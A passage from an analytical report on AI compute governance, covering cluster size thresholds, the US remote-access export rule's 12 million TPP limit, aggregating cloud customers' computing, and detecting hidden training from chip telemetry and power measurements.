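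The executive order applied to whoever acquired, developed or possessed a cluster. That clearly included the company that owned the building and the chips, but it was less clear whether it included a tenant who rented the entire cluster for a year and was the only one who knew what the cluster was doing. Ansari argues that the order showed that reporting by cloud companies is workable, but adds that nobody tested whether the reports would be accurate if someone was trying to deceive the provider.

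The treaty draft would also bar owners from breaking up a covered cluster to escape the definition, or rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring. Governments would submit a register of chips, serial numbers and interconnects every 90 days, and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. These clauses are necessary because a cluster, unlike a chip, can be put together or taken apart in an afternoon.

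### Many weak chips in place of a few strong ones

Replacing strong chips with many weak ones gets around limits on individual chips, but not a limit on a cluster's total speed, unless that limit counts only chips that are themselves controlled. NVIDIA's L2, with a TPP of 1,544, is below the floor of the US export limits. Ten thousand L2s have the arithmetic speed of almost 1,000 H100s, but such a rule would put their total at zero. The treaty draft avoids this by including any hardware that an owner could effectively use for AI.

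How much a developer loses by using weak chips is less certain, and Reuel and colleagues list it among the field's open questions. Part of the loss comes from passing results between more chips. A model with 70 billion 16-bit weights fits on two H100s but needs six of NVIDIA's small L4 cards. Results also travel more slowly between L4s, because each has only the standard connection to its server, at 64 gigabytes per second, while an H100 has a direct link to other chips at 900. More chips also need more servers, cables and floor space.

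Using more chips also means more breakdowns. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in 54 days on about 16,000 H100s, or between eight and nine a day. If a cluster with the same total speed had eight times as many chips, and each failed as often as an H100, there would be about 69 interruptions a day. If each interruption stopped work for ten minutes, the original cluster would lose 6 per cent of its time and the one with more chips 48 per cent. This estimate is closer to a worst case than a forecast, because simpler chips may fail less often and engineers can design the software to carry on without a failed server.

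Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, which Scher and colleagues also list as a covered cluster, is a commercial example on a smaller scale. It joins 384 of the company's own chips with optical links and reaches about 300 petaflops at 16-bit precision. NVIDIA's competing rack reaches about 180 with 72 chips, each more than three times as fast as Huawei's. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Huawei's system used almost four times as much electricity in total, or 2.3 times as much per operation. Using more chips, cables and power to build a faster system from slower chips can be worthwhile where electricity is plentiful and stronger chips are unavailable.

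Because of the losses, total TPP overstates what a cluster of weak chips can do. Rule-writers are usually safer accepting this error than correcting it. A discount for weak chips would depend on the model, the network and the engineers' skill, and owners would have an incentive to claim the largest discount they could.

### Where to put the line

Scher and colleagues chose 16 H100-equivalents partly because few individuals own that much hardware, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. They also thought governments would find lower limits increasingly hard to enforce. They expect sites with 100,000 chips to be easy to find and sites with 10,000 fairly easy, are unsure about 1,000, and think finding sites may become quite difficult below 100. At 16, a government would therefore already depend on sales records, informants and honest declarations. They leave open lowering the limit to eight.

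Koopmanschap and Barten give an idea of how large such a search would be. They report that Epoch AI has identified the buildings that house 15 per cent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips and the owners of about 78 per cent. Epoch AI attributes 1.12 million of the rest to China, and the remaining 3.36 million belong to smaller companies or unidentified owners. If these chips were in groups averaging 100, a regulator enforcing the treaty's limit would have 33,600 extra sites to register and check. Many would be easy to find once registration was compulsory, but if only 1 per cent of these chips stayed hidden, there would be enough for 2,100 groups of 16.

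A low limit also covers many people who pose no risk. Any university department with three eight-chip H100 servers would exceed it. A gaming café might too, if officials counted gaming cards as AI chips, since 82 of NVIDIA's RTX 4080 cards have more total speed and memory than 16 H100s. Whether a rule should cover a university depends on its other limits. A university with 300 H100s could reach 10²⁴ operations in 98 days, which is enough for a training run prohibited under the treaty draft. It would need almost 27 years to reach 10²⁶, so there was no reason to include it under the executive order.

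A high limit can instead miss sites capable of large training runs. A site with 30,000 H100s could also finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in 98 days, and the executive order didn't require its owner to report the site. Satellites can find sites of that size, but without a register, officials have no easy way to learn who owns them or what chips are inside.

The choice is easier if different duties start at different sizes. Registering a cluster might take a university an afternoon, whereas moving its chips to a monitored facility would disrupt research for months. A law could require registration from about 100 H100-equivalents, and inspections only for clusters large enough to complete a prohibited or reportable run within a year. That would be about 800 H100s for a run of 10²⁵ FLOP and about 8,000 for 10²⁶. If several registered clusters worked on one job, the law could base the inspection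 requirement on their combined size. A rule meant to prevent any secret project anywhere can't be so lenient, because regulators would most need to know about the clusters below the registration limit.

Scher and colleagues also consider starting with the largest sites. Governments would bring data centres with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents under monitoring within 10 days, those with more than 10,000 in the following 30 days, and smaller ones later. Monitoring would then expand as inspectors learned the work, but a government that meant to cheat would have more time to hide its smaller clusters.

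Any low limit becomes stricter as chips get faster. Three H100 servers were needed to exceed 16 H100-equivalents, but a single server with eight B200s is as fast as about 18 H100s. A laboratory that replaces one old server with a new one can therefore end up owning a covered cluster. Raising the limit to 32 would exempt the laboratory for another generation of chips, but it would also cut the time an unmonitored cluster needs to reach 10²⁴ operations from five years to two and a half.

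## Counting the computing a cloud customer can reach

If a rule counts only the chips a company owns, a company that rents all of its 5,000 chips has a total of zero. The chips count towards the cloud provider's total instead, although the provider may not know what the customer is training. US export rules for pre-approved data-centre companies have used this kind of count. According to an unofficial copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile, last checked in August 2026, some of these companies could place no more than 25 per cent of their AI computing power outside certain countries. Computing power here meant aggregate TPP, the sum of the total processing performance of all the chips owned by the company, its parents and its subsidiaries. If such a company owned 100,000 H100s and rented 90,000 of them to one customer, the limit would have applied to the company as before and not to the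 customer.

### What a rule on rented computing has to define

A billing account is the easiest unit to count, but one company can open several accounts. Regulators therefore have to add up the computing available to all of a legal entity's accounts, then to all the entities under the same parent company. Resellers complicate this, because the company that pays the data centre may rent the chips to someone the data centre's operator doesn't know about.

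The period matters because a limit on speed and a limit on total operations can cover different customers. At 16-bit precision and 40 per cent utilisation, a customer who rents 800 H100s for a weekend can perform about 5.5 × 10²² operations. One who rents 700 for a year can perform 8.7 × 10²⁴, about 160 times as many. A speed limit set at 750 H100s would cover the first customer but not the second.

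Rule writers must also choose whether to count the capacity a provider offers or the capacity a customer uses. Suppose a cloud company lets a customer start up to 1,000 H100s at any time, and the customer runs 100 on average. The customer has access to 15.8 million TPP and uses about 1.6 million. Counting use is fairer to customers who pay for capacity they seldom need, but the provider only learns the figure afterwards. Counting the capacity offered lets the provider comply in advance by lowering the account's maximum.

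### The limit of 12 million

The American rule on remote access, in force since 19 November 2026, sets its threshold in computing speed. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips, or servers that contain them, to a foreign data centre if it knows that the centre gives or will give certain companies access to more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP. These companies have their headquarters or ultimate parent in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo. Buchanan Ingersoll & Rooney's *Your Cloud Just Became A Border Crossing* (2026) counts 22 such countries, including China, Russia and Iran. The threshold as the law firms quote it has no time period, so on its face a weekend's access counts as much as a year's. The word "access" also suggests that the threshold counts the capacity offered rather than the capacity used.

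A National Law Review article (2026) on the rule converts the limit into a maximum number of each chip. The last two columns of the table show how many operations that many chips could perform in 90 days at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Chip | Number that exceeds the limit | Operations in 90 days, 16-bit | Operations in 90 days, 8-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 or H200 | 758 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 × 10²⁴ |
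| AMD MI325X | 574 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 × 10²⁴ |
| B200 | 334 | 2.3 × 10²⁴ | 4.7 × 10²⁴ |
| B300 | 223 | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 3.1 × 10²⁴ |

The B300 does less work within the limit because its TPP is based on its unusually fast 4-bit arithmetic. Four of NVIDIA's 72-chip B300 racks together exceed 12 million TPP.

A customer just within the limit could still use 757 H100s, which provide as many chip-hours in 147 days as DeepSeek used to pre-train DeepSeek-V3. They could complete a fine-tuning run of 10²² operations in about nine hours. If each H100 generated 1,260 tokens a second with a 70-billion-parameter model, which is close to the maximum for short conversations, together they could produce about 82 million 1,000-token answers a day.

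The limit is a much greater obstacle to the largest training runs. At Meta's training speed per chip, 757 H100s would take more than four and a half years to train Llama 3.1 405B. At 40 per cent utilisation, they would take over ten years to reach 10²⁶ operations at 16 bits, or about five at 8 bits. Customers can still rent more with a licence, and BIS considers applications case by case. Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) takes this to mean that BIS is open to granting licences, but notes that BIS hasn't explained which factors it will weigh.

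Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that aggregate TPP includes only the chip types the rule specifies. The H20 falls outside the published limits for those types, so it apparently adds nothing to the total, however useful it is for generating text.

### Whose access counts, and where

It is unclear whether a data centre must add together the computing power that its covered customers can access. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s at one site. Each has access to 4.7 million TPP, and together they have 14.2 million. In explaining the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refers to access for "an entity" in one place and for "companies" in another. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer concludes that the rule doesn't clearly settle the matter. Until BIS clarifies it, a cautious operator would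 use the combined total.

The limit also applies across "linked data centers", which are facilities whose physical or digital connections let them operate together by sharing resources, balancing workloads and replicating data. Executive Order 14110 used network speed, whereas this test depends on what the connection allows the sites to do. That suits distributed training better but is harder to measure.

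Law firms' summaries differ on whether data centres need all three functions or only one to count as linked, which could change the result for many cloud companies. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's summary joins the functions with "and", whereas Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) uses "or". Two data centres that only keep backup copies of each other's files replicate data but don't balance workloads, so they would be linked under Katten's wording but not under the other. The phrase "as a unified whole", which WilmerHale quotes from the rule, favours the narrower reading, because backups alone don't make two sites work as one.

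The rule also covers access through an intermediary. Holland & Knight quote BIS's explanation that it applies to remote access by a customer outside the embargoed countries if that customer trains models for a covered company, helps to train them or provides the company with models. Providing models could include ordinary AI services. Suppose a French company runs a chatbot on 2,000 rented H100s, and a Chinese retailer buys 1 per cent of its output. Counting only the retailer's share gives 20 chips, far below the limit, while counting the whole deployment as computing provided "for" the retailer gives a total well above it. Counting the share is more sensible, since the retailer can't direct the other 1,980 chips, but a French company with many Chinese customers would then have to track their combined use.

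### The test of more than half

Section 744.23 of the regulations already required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere "for an entity" with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or an embargoed country. BIS now says this requirement has always covered chips for a data centre whose "exclusive or primary" remote user is such a company. It defines primary as "greater than 50 percent of total compute".

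The two tests cover different sites. The table assumes that each site contains only H100s and has one covered customer.

| H100s at the site | H100s the customer rents | Aggregate TPP rented | Above 12 million? | More than half? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 250 | 4.0 million | No | Yes |
| 2,000 | 700 | 11.1 million | No | No |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 15.8 million | Yes | No |
| 1,000 | 900 | 14.2 million | Yes | Yes |

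A test based on a customer's share of a data centre's total compute prevents a Chinese company from having someone else build a small data centre mainly for its use. But the share depends on whether "total compute" means capacity or use. A customer who rents 40 per cent of a site's chips and keeps them busy 90 per cent of the time does two-thirds of the site's computing if the other chips are busy only 30 per cent of the time. If the test measures use, a data centre could cross the threshold because its other customers used less computing that month.

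### What suppliers have to know

A supplier's licence duty depends on what it knows, but it can't escape the duty by avoiding questions. In US export law, knowledge includes awareness that something is highly probable. Under the rule, a chip seller is expected to obtain information about how a data centre screens its customers, including whether persons in Macau or an embargoed country own or control any of them, directly or indirectly. According to National Law Review, the purpose is to stop companies from avoiding the rule through restructurings or spin-offs. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, the seller is presumed to know of a prohibited use until it has resolved the doubt.

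These questions go further than the definition of a covered company. A Chinese investor's 15 per cent shareholding doesn't by itself make a Singapore start-up a covered company. The data centre still has to find out about the investor, because control can come from voting rights or contracts as well as from a large shareholding. A seller who supplies fifty data centres may also receive sensitive information about the customers of fifty competing companies.

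National Law Review reports that a seller who ships without a licence must tell the data centre that it will need authorisation if it later starts providing the restricted access. The data centre must then keep track of its customers. Data centres abroad that American companies operate are not exempt.

The rule doesn't cover data centres inside the United States, because it applies only to exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Under this rule alone, a Chinese company could therefore rent 10,000 H100s in Texas without a licence, but not in Finland. The American authorities can demand records more easily from a company in Texas than from one in Finland, but this rule doesn't require the Texan company to keep any.

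### The quantity limits it replaced

The AI Diffusion Rule, published in January 2025 as the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, limited where large numbers of chips could go, mostly regardless of who rented them. It divided countries into three groups. Companies from the United States and 18 partner countries could generally obtain chips for use in those countries without a licence if they made certain certifications. Macau and the embargoed countries stayed under existing strict controls. Each other country had a national allocation, which Khaleej Times reported was 790 million TPP through 2027, or nearly 50,000 H100s. Companies could obtain more by gaining approved status.

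Small orders didn't count towards the allocation. A customer could receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, after a notice to the government. The November limit is less than half that figure, though the comparison is imperfect because the small-order limit applies to chips delivered in a year and the November limit applies to access at any time.

Under the Diffusion Rule, a data centre in Poland with 60,000 H100s would have exceeded the national allocation by itself, even if it served only Polish hospitals. It would have needed approved status or a larger allocation. Under the November rule, its size does not trigger a licence requirement. A data centre in Japan with 800 H100s would have had no quantity limit under the Diffusion Rule, but if it rents all of them to one Chinese company, it exceeds both the 12 million limit and the one-half test.

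The Diffusion Rule addressed renting in one respect. Owners who bought chips under the exception for partner countries had to certify that they wouldn't rent companies from outside those countries enough computing to train a model the rule controlled, meaning a closed model trained with at least 10²⁶ operations. The limit therefore depended on what the rented computing could train, and 800 H100s would have fallen far below it. BIS also said it was placing no new restrictions on the use of models through applications and programming interfaces, but its November explanation refers to "providing" models, which makes that much less certain.

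Neither approach can fully replace the other. A country allocation restricts many harmless customers, though it also limits how many chips can be stolen, smuggled or put to a new use in one place. An access limit spares those customers but depends on data centre operators knowing who their customers are. BIS never enforced the Diffusion Rule, so there is no record of how its limits would have worked. The November rule still controls chips partly by location, since most buyers in Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence whatever they do with the chips.

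### Reasons and objections

BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls". A Chinese company already needed a licence to obtain advanced chips, and BIS sees little reason why it should get the same computing by renting it. BIS argues that companies could use it to train and run models that help develop weapons, conduct cyber-espionage or spread disinformation. BIS may also act against countries that tolerate evasion, for example by restricting imports from them. According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became leading importers of advanced American chips after the controls on China tightened, and data centres there sold computing to Chinese customers. That supports the claim that renting weakened the chip controls, though import figures don't measure how much of the computing went to China.

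The main legal objection concerns BIS's authority. WilmerHale points out that BIS supported the Remote Access Security Act, a bill to extend export law to access through cloud computing, and that Congress hasn't passed it. If BIS needed the bill, it is unclear how it can regulate the same activity without it. BIS addresses this by requiring a licence for moving chips and treating a change to a prohibited use as a transfer. This is persuasive for a new shipment, because export law has long restricted goods that the seller knows are for a particular use, but less so for a data centre that signs a new customer without moving any chips.

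Data centres that were already providing covered companies with a "significant volume" of computing must obtain a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue doing so. Applying by then isn't enough. The rule doesn't define "significant volume" or specify what happens if BIS hasn't answered an application by the deadline. According to WilmerHale, the rule also doesn't identify which prohibition such a licence would lift.

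The one-half test has drawn criticism because BIS presents it as an interpretation of a 2023 rule. Holland & Knight quote BIS's advice that companies in violation "should submit a voluntary self disclosure". A data centre operator in Malaysia may have relied on earlier BIS guidance that selling computing capacity wasn't an export, and would now have to decide whether to report itself for something it thought was lawful. Morrison Foerster call BIS's account of past arrangements "contestable". The criticism seems fair, since few readers would have found a 50 per cent limit in the words "for an entity".

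Other objections are practical. Many existing contracts don't entitle a data centre to ask who its customers' customers are, and 90 days is a short time to renegotiate them. These criticisms come from law firms that advise companies affected by the rule and tend to emphasise its drawbacks. But even supporters of the policy need to answer questions such as whether to add customers' computing together. BIS could answer most of these questions by publishing worked examples, though a court or Congress would have to settle the question of authority.

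WilmerHale also sees a sign of disagreement within the government. In its press release, BIS described the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury Department and the National Security Council, although BIS has to administer it.

### What a provider can learn from its own records

To apply the export limit, a provider needs to know who its customers are and how much computing they can reach. To apply a rule on training, it must also estimate what they used that computing for. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers start with records they already keep, such as the type and number of chips, hours, network configuration and bills. A provider can use size and duration to rule out most customers, then examine the rest more closely.

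The first filter uses the chip's peak rate, so it needs no assumption about utilisation. At its 8-bit peak, an H100 performs 7.1 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so 10²⁵ operations take at least 1.4 million H100-hours. A customer with fewer hours can't have reached that total on H100s.

Suppose an invented robotics company in Dublin rents H100s from a cloud company in Finland. Over 120 days, the bills show the following:

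| Rented chips | Time | Chip-hours | Network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | 75 days without a break | 1,152,000 | One fast network |
| 160 | All 120 days | 460,800 | Ordinary links, little internet traffic |
| Up to 48 | Short jobs | 40,000 | Ordinary links |

The total is about 1.65 million chip-hours, enough for at most 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations. The account passes the first filter, so the provider looks at the three groups separately.

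The group of 640 is probably a training job. The customer paid extra for a fast network and kept all the chips for 75 days, which would make little sense for hundreds of unrelated small jobs. The group performed between 1.2 × 10²⁴ operations (at 30 per cent utilisation, with 16-bit arithmetic throughout) and 4.1 × 10²⁴ (at 50 per cent, with 8-bit arithmetic). The number format accounts for more of this range than utilisation does. The bills also don't show whether the customer trained one model or several in succession.

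The 160 chips are harder to classify. They had so little internet traffic that they probably weren't serving the public. They could have been generating training data or attempts for reinforcement learning, or running a private model for the company's own engineers. Even at 40 per cent of their 8-bit peak, they would add only 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations. The short jobs look like experiments and, even at full speed, would add at most about 0.3 × 10²⁴. The highest plausible total is about 5.7 × 10²⁴, so the provider can conclude without looking at the customer's code that the customer very probably didn't reach 10²⁵ on these chips.

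The export limit gives a different result. The two long-running groups contain 800 chips, or 12.7 million TPP, so if the Dublin company's ultimate parent is in Shenzhen, its access exceeds the limit regardless of the size of its training run. If the parent is also in Dublin, the limit doesn't apply. The parent's location is therefore the most important fact for this rule, and it is found in the company register rather than in any technical record.

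If the customer began with another developer's weights, the compute used to train those weights would also count under the European rules, but the provider would need the customer to declare it. The provider also cannot tell whether the customer was renting another 640 chips elsewhere.

### Customers with several providers

A customer can avoid a per-provider limit by dividing its computing among several providers. Three groups of 600 H100s at unrelated companies have 9.5 million TPP each and 28.5 million in total. If the customer connects the groups with its own software, they might count as "linked data centers", but none of the three companies would have an obvious way of knowing. Dividing a training run this way makes it less efficient, but generating synthetic data and serving users are easy to divide because the groups hardly need to communicate.

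To add up a customer's computing, someone has to receive reports from all its providers. The reports would need a common identifier for the customer's ultimate parent company, because one provider may know the customer by its Irish subsidiary and another by its Singaporean one. They would also need to use the same unit and cover the same period. If a customer moves 600 chips' worth of work from one provider to another in June, adding each provider's highest figure for the year gives 1,200 chips, although the customer never had more than 600 at once. Daily reports would mostly prevent this error.

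Resellers can cause double counting. If a data centre leases 700 H100s to a reseller, which rents them to a laboratory, and both companies report the laboratory as the user, the laboratory's total comes to 22.2 million TPP instead of 11.1 million. Requiring a report only from the company that deals with the final user would solve this, but a dishonest reseller could then hide a customer completely. If companies reported the chips' serial numbers, an official could remove duplicates, but the record would have to be much more detailed.

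Detailed records are themselves a risk. A competitor who saw that a company had tripled its rented computing in March could guess that it was training a new model. A foreign government might want the records to find out which laboratory does work for the military. More frequent reporting makes the totals more accurate but also reveals more about each customer's plans.

A reporting threshold would protect most customers from being reported. If providers reported only customers with access to more than 1.2 million TPP, a tenth of the export limit, a university with 75 H100s at one provider would stay out of the register. A company would have to use more than ten providers to exceed the full limit of 12 million TPP without appearing in the register, and would lose much of the convenience of renting. The threshold would also have to apply to the combined total of a customer's accounts at each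 provider.

Encryption could reduce what the register reveals. Providers could replace each parent's name with a code computed from a shared secret key, and an authority could add up the figures for each code and ask for the name only when a total exceeded the limit. The authority must not hold the key, or it could compute the codes for every known AI company and look them up. In a stronger version, the providers use secure multi-party computation to calculate a joint total without showing one another their individual figures. This protects honest customers better, but providers in different countries would have to agree on a system and keep it running, and it can't correct a false figure submitted by a provider.

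## Checking what the chips are doing

A provider's records show how many chips a customer rented and for how long, but they give only indirect evidence of whether the chips were training a model. Physical measurements can be more direct. A chip draws more power while it computes than while it waits for memory, and training alternates between the two in a recognisable pattern. In 2026 several researchers tested, mostly on single chips and small servers, how well power draw and similar signals reveal what a chip is doing.

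### The traces that training leaves

Because of the backward pass, training a model on a token takes about three times as much energy as running the model on it. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) point out in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that a developer can spread this energy use over time or train less, but can't update the weights without it. But an outside observer can't use the ratio directly, because a power reading doesn't show how many tokens the chip processed. A chip that draws 600 watts might be training on 1,000 tokens a second or running inference on 3,000.

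The order of events within a training step is more revealing. During the forward and backward passes, the arithmetic circuits are busy and power is high. The weight update needs little arithmetic but has to read and rewrite every weight, so the chip mostly waits for memory and its power dips. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) found that this update was the clearest sign of training on the chip measured. Inference has no such update. When a model processes a user's prompt, the chip works much as it does in the forward pass of training. When the model generates an answer, memory speed limits the chip and power is usually lower. Training also needs several times more memory than inference, which is another clue.

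When many chips train one model together, they all pause to exchange gradients at about the same time, roughly once a second, so their power swings add up. If each of 10,000 chips varies by 100 watts in step with the others, the site's power varies by 1 megawatt. If each chip ran an unrelated job instead, the swings would partly cancel out and the site's power would typically vary by about 10 kilowatts, because the total of unrelated swings grows only with the square root of the number of chips.

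### From a sensor to an alarm

An analyst cuts a sensor's readings into short windows, often of 5 to 30 seconds, and calculates features for each one, such as the average power, how much it varies and at which frequencies. Another feature can be how closely the readings match a copy of themselves shifted in time. If power rises and falls every two seconds, for example, a copy shifted by two seconds will match closely.

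A classifier then turns the features into a score. Rahman and Tajdari, like Gargiulo and Kulp, use a random forest of several hundred decision trees. Each tree is a sequence of yes-or-no tests on the features. Researchers build the trees from windows whose workloads they already know. One forest separates AI from other work, and a second separates training from inference. The score is roughly the share of trees that vote for training.

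The last step is to choose the threshold score for raising an alarm. If 300 of 400 trees classify a workload as training, the score is 0.75, which raises an alarm at a threshold of 0.5 but not at 0.9. Rahman and Tajdari suggest that a regulator looking for secret training would prefer a low threshold, while a cloud company that doesn't want to trouble honest customers would prefer a higher one.

A simpler rule based on one property of the work would make many mistakes. Rahman and Tajdari measured the ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic on an H100 for 286 configurations of AI work other than training. In 101 of them, or 35 per cent, the ratio was within the range for training. The classifier therefore needs features that describe how the readings change over time.

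### Readings from the chip itself

NVIDIA's chips already report telemetry, which is data about their own operation. Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine of these measurements once a second, including power, temperature, memory in use and traffic to the rest of the server. They made 1,404 runs: 867 of training, 352 of inference and 185 of other work, such as physics simulations, cryptocurrency mining and video processing. They used nine chip models, ranging from a laptop graphics card to the B200.

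The classifier used 166 features per window. On runs it hadn't learned from, it classified 98.2 per cent of 30-second windows correctly. It recognised 98.9 per cent of the training windows (its recall) and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of the others as training (its false-positive rate). Shortening the windows to 5 seconds made almost no difference. The data included 421 runs of disguised training, though the classifier had usually learned from similar disguises.

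The classifier did poorly on unfamiliar hardware only when it had been trained on too few chip models. When trained on a single consumer card, it was often right less than half the time on data-centre chips. Its accuracy rose to between 99.8 and 100 per cent of windows when it was trained on eight of the nine chip models and tested on the ninth. Many of the programs ran on several chip models, so this second test involved new hardware more than new software. A regulator would need a varied collection of recordings and would have to add to it as new chips came out.

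Detection also worked fairly well against disguises the classifier hadn't seen. Accuracy averaged 95.2 per cent, or 92.2 per cent with the hardest attacks included, which Rahman and Tajdari designed with knowledge of the classifier. However, the classifier caught only 43 per cent of the most difficult kind. (Gargiulo and Kulp quote 98.2 per cent for this test, but that is the accuracy on the whole collection.)

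The study's largest machines were servers with eight chips. The runs also left out some very common work, including data processing and chatbots that serve many users at once. Such work may be most of what a cloud company runs. It could cause false alarms, and nobody has measured how often.

### A probe on the power cable

Telemetry passes through software, so whoever controls the machine could report false readings. Gargiulo and Kulp avoided this by clamping a current probe around the power cables of one H200. The probe, which senses the current's magnetic field, took 10 million readings a second. It doesn't measure the steady part of the current, so the classifier had to rely on changes in the current.

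The 930 ordinary recordings, each 5 seconds long, covered 17 language models with 4 to 21 billion weights and 25 non-AI workloads. Each language model was recorded during inference and three kinds of training. On language models it hadn't seen before, the classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. Training made up 55 per cent of the recordings, so labelling every recording "training" would have given 55 per cent accuracy.

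A real monitor could probably use a much cheaper instrument. When Gargiulo and Kulp kept only one reading in 256, or about 38,000 readings a second, accuracy fell only to 95 per cent. Nearly all the useful information was in changes slower than 20,000 cycles a second, and the phases of a training step differed most below 200 cycles a second.

They also made 680 recordings of disguised training. The classifier caught at least 99 per cent of three kinds of disguise without having been trained on them. It caught between 48 and 88 per cent of a fourth kind, and at least 98 per cent after they added a rule aimed at it. The disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent for the models whose speed they reported, so even a developer who escaped detection would need more chip time.

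The test was easier than real monitoring because every training recording contained at least one complete weight update, and the only inference was prompt processing, without generating answers. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) later took two classifiers published by Gargiulo and Kulp and tested them on new recordings from the same type of chip. One flagged all the prompt processing as training, although prompt processing was the only kind of inference it had learned from. The other flagged only 2.4 per cent of it but completely missed one of the hidden training runs. Kimpson's recordings differed from the original ones in sampling rate and model design, so the results don't show that either classifier was badly made, but they do show that a score of 97 per cent in one laboratory doesn't guarantee a similar score elsewhere.

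### Why most alarms could be false

Even an accurate classifier can produce mostly false alarms if training is rare. Suppose that a cloud company checks 10,000 jobs, of which 100 are training, and that Rahman and Tajdari's error rates apply to whole jobs. With a recall of 98.9 per cent, the classifier flags about 99 of the 100 training jobs. It also wrongly flags 3.06 per cent of the other 9,900, or about 303. Only about one in four of the 402 alarms is therefore correct.

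| Training jobs among 10,000 | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 306 | 3% |
| 100 | 99 | 303 | 25% |
| 1,000 | 989 | 275 | 78% |
| 5,000 | 4,945 | 153 | 97% |

Every row uses the same classifier, and only the share of training jobs changes. Rahman and Tajdari report that 97.4 per cent of their alarms were right, but more than half of their runs were training. A cloud company with few training customers shouldn't expect a figure that high.

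The classifier is still useful as a first filter when 100 of 10,000 jobs are training jobs. It reduces the number of jobs that need a closer look from 10,000 to 402, and the 9,598 it clears include only about one training job. The company can improve the result by first using its billing records to exclude customers too small to matter. If that leaves 400 large jobs, including all 100 training jobs, the classifier produces only about 9 false alarms, and 92 per cent of its alarms are correct.

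An alarm is much weaker as proof. If the company suspended every flagged customer in the original example, three-quarters of the suspensions would be mistakes. For nine in ten alarms to be right, the false-positive rate would have to be about 0.11 per cent, and raising the decision threshold that far would make the classifier miss more training. A second test helps only if it makes different mistakes. An independent test with the same error rates would leave about 98 true alarms and 9 false ones, but another classifier that uses the same power readings would probably be wrong about many of the same jobs. It would be better to ask the customer what the job was and check the answer against logs.

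The error rate for whole jobs could be higher or lower, because Rahman and Tajdari measured errors in 30-second windows. A day-long job has 2,880 windows. At an error rate of 3.06 per cent, about 88 would be misclassified in a job that involved no training. If those errors were spread evenly, a rule that flagged a job only when most of its windows were classified as training would almost never raise a false alarm. But errors are likely to cluster, because a program that looks like training at noon will probably still look like training at one o'clock, so some harmless jobs could be flagged all day.

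### Checking a declared job

If the operator declares what a chip is doing, an inspector can check the declaration without classifying an unknown job. Kimpson tested this on one H200, again with a current probe. During a supervised period, the inspector records the chip doing only the declared work. Software learns the pattern in those recordings, without needing examples of open or disguised AI training, and raises an alarm when later readings differ too much from it.

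Kimpson recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work was reading prompts, writing answers and idling. The software compared each 5-second window with the recordings and raised an alarm when three out of five consecutive windows looked unfamiliar. It flagged at least 99.9 per cent of windows with hidden training across five kinds of disguise. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 scored episodes of hidden training, with a typical delay of 3 seconds.

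The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips with one monitor each would produce about 1,100 false alarms an hour. The chip was idle for most of the 8.8 hours and wrote answers for less than half an hour. The monitor raised no false alarms while the chip was writing answers, but that time was so short that Kimpson can't rule out a rate of up to about six an hour during this work.

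The method depends heavily on the original recordings. When Kimpson left idle periods out of them, the monitor sounded an alarm for 99.97 per cent of the time the chip was idle, which an inspector would notice immediately. But if training runs during the recordings, the monitor can learn to accept it and later miss hidden training without any sign of a fault. Inspectors therefore have to control what runs while they record, and occasionally test the monitor with training that closely resembles what somebody might hide.

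The software also needs recordings from several days. In one test, Kimpson used four minutes from a single session, and the software wrongly flagged 29 per cent of the same kind of work on other days. With recordings from several sessions, it wrongly flagged 0.6 per cent of the time windows on the test day in which the chip was generating answers.

An alarm from this method means the chip was doing undeclared work, which may have nothing to do with training. The monitor was in alarm almost constantly when the chip did undeclared non-AI work, while a classifier built to recognise training raised no alarm. Kimpson compares such an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear inspections, which starts an inquiry but doesn't by itself show that anyone broke an agreement. An operator could trigger an alarm by updating a chatbot and forgetting to tell the inspector.

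The better approach depends on how predictable the work is. A cloud company with thousands of customers, who can change their programs at any time, can't record every job in advance, so it needs a classifier. A data centre under a treaty might run a few declared services for months. It would be reasonable to require its operator to report each change, and inspectors could then make new recordings. But Kimpson tested only one small model, with 168 million weights, and nobody knows how much recording a company that serves dozens of large models would need.

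### A meter for the whole site

Putting a probe on every chip would be a large job in a data centre with 100,000 of them. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) instead looked for the rhythm of training in a whole site's power supply. They had no measurements from a real site, so they tested the method on simulated power data.

In the simulation, power use during training rises and falls between 0.5 and 1.5 times a second. The rate drifts during a run because of hot chips, slow components and network congestion. A test that looks for one fixed frequency caught 98 per cent of runs when the rate was steady but only 59 per cent when it drifted slightly. Kimpson and colleagues therefore adapted a method used in sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It splits five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and finds the strongest frequencies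 in each. It then looks for a path through the frames that follows strong frequencies without large jumps, and raises an alarm if the signal along that path is strong enough.

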